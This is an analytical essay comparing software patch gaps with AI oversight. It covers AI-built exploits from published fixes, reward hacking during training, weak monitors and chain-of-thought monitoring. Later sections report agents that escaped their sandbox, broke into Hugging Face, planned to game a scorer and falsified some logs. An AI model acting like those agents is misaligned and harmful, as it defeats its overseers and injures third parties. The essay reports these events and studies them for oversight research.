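Mandiant counts the days from the release of each flaw's fix to the first known attack. The count is negative if the attack came first, so an average of −7 means the first attack came a week before the fix, on average. But the average covers only the small share of flaws that attackers used. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026 and found that attackers exploited between 1.4% and 2.4% of them, depending on the product group.

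The average also mixes two kinds of attack. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, counts 97 zero-days and 41 N-days among the 138 exploited flaws in the 2023 figures. If attackers exploit five zero-days ten days before the fix and five N-days 20 days after it, the average is 5 days. With seven zero-days and three N-days, the average drops to −1 day, even though the timing for each kind is unchanged.

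A falling average can therefore have several causes. Attackers may be using more zero-days, or makers may be taking longer to respond to them. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* raises the possibility that investigators are catching zero-days they used to miss. The average would also fall if users installed fixes so quickly that attackers gave up on N-days, which would be good news. AI probably explains little of the fall so far, since Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

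A few extreme cases can also change the average a lot. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that Mandiant excluded 15 flaws with unusually long delays to get its 2023 average of five days. With them, the average was 47 days. If the other 123 flaws averaged five days, those 15 must have averaged more than a year. The dates are also rough. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that victims and investigators rarely publish the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter. A date that rough can be off by more than the whole seven days.

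The 41 N-days of 2023 are more informative about patching, because their fixes came before the exploits. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the fix, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. For nearly half of these flaws, owners had more than a month to install the fix before the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* adds that publication of exploit code did not consistently predict when attacks began. Attackers seemed to care more about how hard a flaw was to exploit and what they gained from it.

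### Attacks before disclosure

The security company Qualys measured instead from the day a flaw became public. In Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, attackers had working exploits for half of 52 high-profile flaws before that day. Organisations repaired 88% of the 52, or about 46 flaws, more slowly than attackers exploited them, and were in time for only about six. For roughly 26 of the 46, organisations could not have been in time, because they could not repair a flaw they had not heard of. For the other 20 or so, they had some time after disclosure but didn't act fast enough.

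Qualys sells tools for managing fixes and chose flaws that had drawn a lot of attention, so its sample probably looks worse than exploited flaws in general. Still, its result resembles Mandiant's. Attackers are already using a large share of exploited flaws when those flaws become public, and only earlier detection could prevent those first attacks.

Fast patching still matters for zero-days because most victims are attacked later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025 before a fix existed, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released the fix.

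*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which uses the European Union's database of flaws, reports a much steeper fall in time to exploit than Mandiant does. The median was about 550 days for flaws published in 2019–21 and between 3 and 11 days, depending on severity, for those published in 2024–26. Part of the fall arises because the data end on 1 July 2026. A flaw published in May could show a delay of two months at most, since any slower attacks on it had not happened yet. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* avoids this problem by tracking every flaw for the same length of time after publication.

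### How long fixes take

Makers first have to write the fix. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-hunters, that this took 52 days on average in 2021. Installing the fix then takes more time. xm4ch1ne gives figures from the security company Edgescan of about 48 to 76 days to repair serious flaws. Those figures changed little over the years in which Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days to below zero.

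Large organisations are slower still when all their open flaws are counted. Most take about five months to close half of them, according to Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*. If they close the same share of the remaining flaws each month, they close 13% in the first month and still have 19% open after a year. These figures include minor flaws that administrators reasonably leave for later, so they may fix dangerous ones sooner.

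A well-run system can do much better. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managed fleets of computers, typically gets an update to 90% of machines in seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Firefox downloads its updates automatically and needs only a restart, but both systems still have a patch gap.

### What a fix gives away

A fix changes the part of the program that contained the mistake. Anyone who has both versions can compare them, which narrows the search for the flaw from millions of lines to a few. They still have to work out why the old code was dangerous and how to exploit it. If the program is open source, they can read the change directly, often before users can install the fix. Otherwise, they have to reconstruct the change from the compiled program.

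People were slow to exploit N-days. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much faster AI could do it.

The first test used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. For each one, the models got the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no description of the flaw. The second, harder test used 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, whose source code isn't public. The models had three attempts at each task.

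| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashed the old version (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: built a working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashed the old version (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: built a full exploit | 0 | 8 |

The two models were nearly equal at locating and triggering the flaws but differed widely in their ability to exploit them. A published fix therefore mainly removes the advantage of being better at finding flaws. The main remaining obstacle is building an exploit, which Mythos Preview could do.

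Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting the fastest attempt at each. The median gap between a fix appearing in the public code and the Firefox release that contained it was 19 days, and the gap for the first exploit was 18 days. An attacker with this model who was watching Mozilla's public code could have had a working exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix.

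On Windows, the 18 crashes cost about $2,200 and took less than six hours. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight before any machine on Autopatch's usual schedule received the update. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one rated unlikely. Administrators who use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may now be postponing the wrong ones.

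The tests left out several parts of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the component on its own, so an attack on the whole browser would also have to escape its sandbox. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker must also find targets, reach them and avoid notice. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no special expertise could now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because experts had prepared the tools and the test machines, and Anthropic allowed few people to use Mythos Preview.

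### With and without the fix

Xiao and colleagues gave every model the fix, so their results don't show how much it helped. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) tested that directly. Its benchmark has 100 known flaws from 53 open-source projects, but agents get only the compiled programs, as they would with commercial software. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered 88% of the flaws and gained control in 20% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85% and gained control in 6%, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 triggered 64% and never gained control.

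Wijayadi and colleagues also ran Codex on 20 of the tasks without giving it the fixed version. With the fix, its rate of successful exploits rose from 10% to 25% and its rate of triggering the flaw from 55% to 90%, while the average cost fell from about $37 a task to $31.

The rise from 10% to 25% means five tasks solved instead of two, which could easily be luck. When Wijayadi and colleagues repeated Codex's runs on 20 tasks, Codex succeeded in 11.7% of single runs on average. It reached 25% only with three tries at each task. The agents' working records are better evidence that fixes help. In 17 of 26 successful attempts, the agent found the flaw it exploited through differences between the old and fixed versions. In four others, Codex judged the repaired flaw too weak to be worth exploiting and found a more useful one in the old version.

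A published fix can help an attacker even when the flaw it closes is minor. But the best agent failed to exploit four-fifths of the programs, even though the test lacked some standard protections. Neither benchmark measures how often criminals have used AI to turn published fixes into exploits against real targets.

### More reports than repairs

Better detection can also delay fixes. In April 2026, about a month into Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. By late May, Project Glasswing's count of serious flaws had passed 10,000, and someone had to check each one, repair it and release the fix.

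Suppose a project receives 40 genuine reports a month and can fix 30. After a year, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one waits four months. If a better AI searcher raises the number of reports to 60 a month, the queue after a year is 360 and the wait is 12 months. The overseer's capability gap g has shrunk, but T has grown by more.

Makers could avoid much of this by fixing the dangerous flaws first. If attackers would exploit 1.4% to 2.4% of Glasswing's 10,000 flaws, as they did with published flaws in general, only about 140 to 240 need urgent attention, but it is hard to know which. In the data behind *Certifying Ghosts*, 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day had received a predicted chance of exploitation below 10%. Makers who fixed flaws in the order of such predictions would have left many of the most urgent ones until late.

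Organisations also have a backlog of fixes to install. Qualys reports that the volume of critical flaws its customers had to deal with grew 6.5-fold over four years, and that a larger share remained open after a week and after a month.

### Can AI write the repairs?

AI could shorten the queue by writing fixes as well as reports. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks from 32 projects written in C and C++. Each agent received the code and an input that made the code crash. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of the tasks but solved only 59.2% of them. Across all 11 agents, the averages were 83.1% and 45.3%.

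A repair counted as successful only if it stopped related inputs from causing the same error and left the program's behaviour on harmless inputs unchanged, judged against a repair that people had checked. Codex produced 81 repairs that stopped the original crash but failed these tests. In 41 of them, it added a check near the crash without fixing the underlying mistake elsewhere in the code. In another task, an agent called Buttercup stopped the crash by deleting a whole feature.

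Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task lifted Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. But Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. Only 92 of the 300 flaws in an older benchmark were of that kind, so agents should do better on an ordinary mix.

An incomplete repair can be worse than a late one. About one in six of Codex's repairs that stopped the original crash still let a related input trigger the same flaw. If a maker published such a repair after testing it only against the original crash, attackers could use the change to find a flaw that was still open on fully updated machines. Makers can catch many of these failures by testing repairs on related inputs. Shen and colleagues generated such inputs by fuzzing for ten minutes with each of two methods. Changes in the program's behaviour are harder to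 catch, because a maker has no finished repair to compare with.

### The inequality with real delays

The Firefox test gave a margin of about two months, and g is zero if the overseer is as capable as the strongest systems. In that case, if the maker needs Project Zero's average of 52 days to write a fix and a managed Windows fleet needs 11 days to install it, T is 63 days and the fix arrives a couple of days late.

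Against criminals who have to wait for such models to become widely available, the margin might be nine months or more. If an organisation takes five months to close half its flaws, T for that half would be about 6.7 months, so an overseer could be about two months behind and the fixes would still arrive in time. The other half would take longer to close, which would soon use up those two months.

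These sums assume that the fix itself doesn't help the attacker. Once a fix is public, an attacker who can build an exploit from it in x days no longer needs to find the flaw at all. If users need p days to install the fix, counting from the first public trace of it, they are safe from that attacker only when

p ≤ x

This condition doesn't depend on the overseer's capability gap or the original margin. An overseer may find a flaw years before anyone else could, but publishing the fix starts a new race that depends only on how fast users update. The table compares some real delays with the month that most attackers needed in the 2020 figures, and with a single day.

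| Who has to update | Time until protected (p) | If x is 30 days | If x is 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox users, at the study's median gap | 19 days | In time | 18 days late |
| Firefox users, with weekly releases | Up to 7 days | In time | Up to 6 days late |
| Managed Windows fleet | 11 days | In time | 10 days late |
| Large organisation, half of its flaws | About 150 days | 120 days late | 149 days late |

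(The Firefox rows leave out the time users take to restart the browser.)

Good patching was therefore enough against most attackers of 2020, but an attacker who needs only one day now beats every patching schedule in the table. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one, so fewer users are at risk on any given day, but attackers can still exploit a flaw before users have the update. To prevent this, a software maker would have to keep the change out of public view until the update is ready and then get it installed within hours. A company that runs its own online service can come close, since it can repair its servers before it tells anyone. A hospital can't do the same with a medical device that its supplier updates on a fixed schedule.

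When defenders can't install a fix fast enough, they can protect the affected system in the meantime. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products, recommends that organisations approve emergency measures in advance, such as cutting off public access to the system. Such a measure takes minutes to apply, but someone has to accept losing the service for a while. He thinks the time between disclosure and attack has already largely vanished, and worries more about how many exploits defenders will face at once.

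Xiao and colleagues expect a more lasting improvement from writing fewer flaws into software. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the mistakes behind the Firefox and Windows exploits, and other protections can block a whole class of exploits at once. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited with standard protections switched on, and Codex then exploited only two. Some of that drop is chance. In their repeated runs, Codex succeeded in seven of 15 attempts on programs that it had exploited at least once, so it would perhaps have exploited nine of the 20 again without any new protection. A drop from nine to two would still be a large improvement, and the protections don't require anyone to find the individual flaws.

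Software makers will need years to rewrite old code, though, and many serious flaws have nothing to do with memory. The three that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. In two of them, the software didn't properly check who was allowed to do something, and in the third it trusted data from outsiders. All three were zero-days, and rewriting the programs in Rust would not by itself have removed any of them.

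## Does the software record carry over to AI overseers?

An AI overseer can also have flaws. In reinforcement learning, the grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, has a flaw if it scores some kind of wrong answer as right. A system exploits the flaw by giving that kind of answer. These flaws are mostly harder to catch early than mistakes in code, although developers can often repair them faster.

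### No crash to report

Crashing a program proves that it has a flaw, and anyone with a copy can repeat the crash. But when a bad answer fools an AI grader, the grader gives it the same high score as good work. Someone can detect the mistake only by finding the right answer another way.

How hard that is depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if it has a clear test of success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People find some fuzzy tasks easy, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus, but are much less reliable on others, such as judging what an experiment on one AI model implies about the next. If human judges share a mistaken view on a question like that, consulting more judges will not reveal the mistake.

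Even a suspicious score can have an innocent cause. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had AI agents match orders with delivery records while they could see a score for the share completed. In three scripted examples, the score was perfect although the agent had done only half the work. One agent had made honest mistakes, and the other two had manipulated the score. To tell them apart, Kezendirane replayed each episode and undid the suspected manipulation to see whether the score fell. This works in a small simulation where the right answers are known, but someone overseeing open-ended research doesn't have those answers.

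### Pressure throughout training

Mozilla can search new Firefox code before any attacker has a copy. A developer can also test a grader in advance, but the results may mean little once training starts, because training keeps producing new answers and reinforces whatever scores well.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems that had a loophole. A much larger judge, with 235 billion parameters, read the answers and penalised any use of the loophole it detected. Each run produced about 102,000 answers. In most runs, the smaller model still ended up gaming the task.

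The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to their performance. Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with artificial ones that had the correct answers but randomly gave the wrong verdict 10% or 30% of the time. The artificial monitors did as well or better, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

A monitor with 10% random errors still catches nine in ten attempts of every kind, so its errors have no pattern for a model to learn. In this experiment, that made honest attempts worth about 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.8 for gaming. But suppose a real judge is right about 95% of answers and always wrong about one kind. If training reinforces that kind of answer, the judge will soon be wrong most of the time.

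More capable judges still lost less accuracy during training. Wong and colleagues also tried better-designed monitors on two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies, and some of these monitors reduced gaming to its level before training.

OpenAI found similar pressure in the training behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden original and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. Wei Dai had warned that training can spread an exploit before overseers notice it, and this case shows that it has happened at a leading company.

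### Repairs that bring new mistakes

A sound software patch removes a flaw and leaves almost everything else in the program unchanged. But retraining an AI grader to correct one mistake may create others, because it changes the weights the grader uses for all its judgements.

Even new instructions can have this effect. Kezendirane gave a monitor with 8 billion parameters a prompt that named two forms of manipulation. The monitor caught 13 of 14 attempts to game the score but also accused 20 of 35 agents that had failed honestly. With a second prompt, which defined manipulation by its effect on the score, the monitor accused none of the honest agents but caught only 4 of the 14 attempts.

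Wong and colleagues had more success with a detector trained on examples from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the detector in place, the model never started gaming and showed no sign of adapting to the detector. The detector also kept gaming down in seven new runs, but there the model's internal activity shifted in a way that made the detector less reliable.

AI developers have one large advantage over software makers. They usually run the grader themselves, so a repair takes effect at once, with no patch gap. They may still have to discard or retrain the system that learned from the old grader, since it keeps whatever behavior the flaw rewarded.

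### Sharing a model and its blind spots

Attackers and defenders of software can often use the same AI model, which leaves no capability gap between them, but not always. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, while much of the attack came from a model that only OpenAI had.

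An AI developer can always get an equally capable overseer by having its newest model check a copy of itself, but it is running the check because it doesn't yet know whether to trust that model. Even a trustworthy copy might not help much, because it would probably share the original's blind spots. Using an older or smaller model avoids the trust problem, but the overseer is then less capable than the model it checks.

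FAR AI's experiments with the Go program KataGo show that a strong system can miss a weakness in its own play. KataGo became superhuman by playing against copies of itself, so it always faced an opponent of its own strength. Self-play left a specific weakness that FAR AI's adversary, a program with much less training, found by practising against KataGo.

An overseer's general strength is therefore weak evidence that it has no exploitable flaw. The same experiment also shows that a weaker searcher can find flaws in a stronger system if it can practise against that system, so developers could train small models to attack a grader before using it. But a system being trained against the grader gets the same kind of practice, and much more of it.

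### Weaker models as guards

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances depend on the gap between it and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. Each model received one Elo rating as an attacker and another as an overseer. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them gives the chance of winning:

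P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

A is the attacker's rating and O is the overseer's. The overseer has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if the attacker is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off once further capability stops helping. The slope can differ between attackers and overseers, so a 400-point gap in general capability can become a larger or smaller gap in skill at a particular game.

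They also calculated what happens if overseers work in stages, as in Hubinger's scheme, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each stage is easier than a single large jump, but every stage has to succeed. If each of four stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time. The table gives the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap, using the number of stages that gives the overseer the best chance.

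| Game | The overseer's task | Success | What the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% | Other group sizes and players of mixed ability |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Debaters who cooperate to deceive the judge |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% | Attacks spread across several files |
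| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% | Whether an AI could carry out its plan in reality |

The judge's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, but 400 points is a large gap. By the same formula, people on Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. A 100-point gap, at which they would prefer it 64% of the time, is closer to what most oversight plans mean by a slightly weaker overseer.

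The figure for Backdoor Code probably depends on extending the fitted lines beyond the models that played. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers won not much more than 50% of the time against the weakest reviewers. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer than those of weaker attackers, which is encouraging for weak overseers. The backdoors were often obvious to people, though, so the result may not hold for subtler ones.

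In all four games, the attackers were instructed to play their part but were not trained against the overseer. The results therefore leave out the pressure of such training, which Wong and colleagues found very damaging. The calculation for several stages also assumes that the stages are independent, although an overseer that wrongly approves one model might pass its mistake on to the next.

### Catching models that game their tests

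OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a weaker model could catch a stronger one gaming programming tests by reading the stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. As Wong and colleagues recount, the researchers also found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can fail to stop the gaming and can make the reasoning less revealing.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In Kezendirane's study, monitors read a record of an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The agent had 8 billion parameters. A monitor with 3 billion parameters caught none or two of the agent's 14 attempts to game the score, depending on the prompt. Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught six or nine from the same records and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Fourteen attempts are too few to estimate the detection rates precisely, but the weaker monitor was plainly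 of little use.

Gemini, the stronger monitor, flagged none of 30 episodes of a form of gaming that no prompt had named, though it usually described correctly what the agent had done. The 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged all 25 such episodes in a repeat test, but its explanations described things that had not happened. When Kezendirane gave it more evidence, it also flagged 15 of 25 honest episodes that looked similar, so its earlier success was probably luck.

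A short program with two fixed rules caught all 14 known kinds of gaming attempt. A very weak overseer can therefore be enough to catch a kind of gaming that somebody has identified, much as a simple scanner can find a software flaw already in the public catalogue, but discovering a new kind is harder.

A more capable monitor helps only when the system's reasoning contains evidence of the flaw. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors that read models' reasoning missed gaming more often than they raised false alarms. On programming tasks, the reasoning often included a draft of the solution, which a more capable monitor could check. On a task where models had learned a bias in judging answers, their reasoning rarely mentioned the bias, and the more capable monitor caught no more than the weaker one. Whether an overseer can detect such a flaw may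 therefore depend more on what the system reveals than on the overseer's capability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test described earlier, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test's scorer worked. The dates below come from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

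| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An OpenAI team saw some of this at about the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service | An alarm went off, and on-call staff traced it to the test but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, closed the known routes and restarted its tests |
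| 8 July | Reached the internet by a new route | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the developer that was supposed to be supervising the agents. Hugging Face used AI to pick out the warning signs from its security records. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

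The agents exploited both previously unknown flaws and publicly known ones. In June they took control of the internal service through a flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI closed it on 5 and 6 July and reported it to the service's maker, but the agents were back on the internet less than two days after the repaired service came online. OpenAI says they got past its controls this time through a separate, previously unknown flaw. When the agents took over OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, they used a public exploit for a Linux flaw that was already public, along with passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face did not say in its announcement whether it had known of the flaws in its own systems.

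An overseer would have had almost no time to find the new flaws before they were exploited, because the agents that found them also exploited them. It would have had much longer to notice what the agents were doing. The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it identified both the message board and the test but decided that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the message board's significance in early July. A more capable detector would not by itself have corrected those decisions.

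OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the system reads models' reasoning, and these agents wrote very openly in theirs about trying to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so detecting it in hindsight is weak evidence that the system would detect the next one. The alert would also have prevented the break-in only if staff had stopped the test in response.

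The test had flaws too. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a passing answer for any task. They held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have exploited the scorer but did not know it.

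The two investigations differ on whether overseers could trust the agents' records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. METR's team spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. The team did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

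### When AI does the safety research

Many researchers hope to hand much of alignment research to AI. In one plan for doing so, each generation of agents helps to assess the safety of the next, and developers deploy the next one if the assessment is good enough. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that this plan could end in disaster even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone.

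The assessment depends on fuzzy judgements that people make badly, so it will contain mistakes that nobody notices. Research done by people has such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in research done by AI to be harder to find. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. AI agents also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect, produce more work than people can check carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

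Agents built from the same model are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they would all be wrong whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. A combined assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if each study's own uncertainty had been estimated carefully.

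Software makers eventually learn about many of the flaws they missed because someone reports or exploits them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have no equally safe way to learn of their mistakes, since a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a system that does irreversible harm.

The best reply is that researchers can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes before relying on those reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose having one team plant errors in a collection of research papers while another looks for them with AI help. They also suggest having non-experts judge questions to which experts know the answers, or having agents try to reproduce finished research that they had not seen in training. Developers could also split a difficult judgement into parts, which helps if people judge each part more reliably than the whole. Researchers don't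 yet know whether alignment questions can usually be split this way.

These tests would let developers measure the error rate, and developers could refuse to deploy a system when the rate was too high. But the tests have the same weakness as a benchmark of known software flaws. Reviewers might catch every planted error and still miss errors that training has selected because they are hard to see.

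Developers also get more feedback than the argument implies, because some failures are serious but not irreversible. The Hugging Face break-in exposed faults in OpenAI's training, tests and monitoring in time for the company to change all three. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. Agents that did try to deceive reviewers might leave developers much less evidence to learn from.
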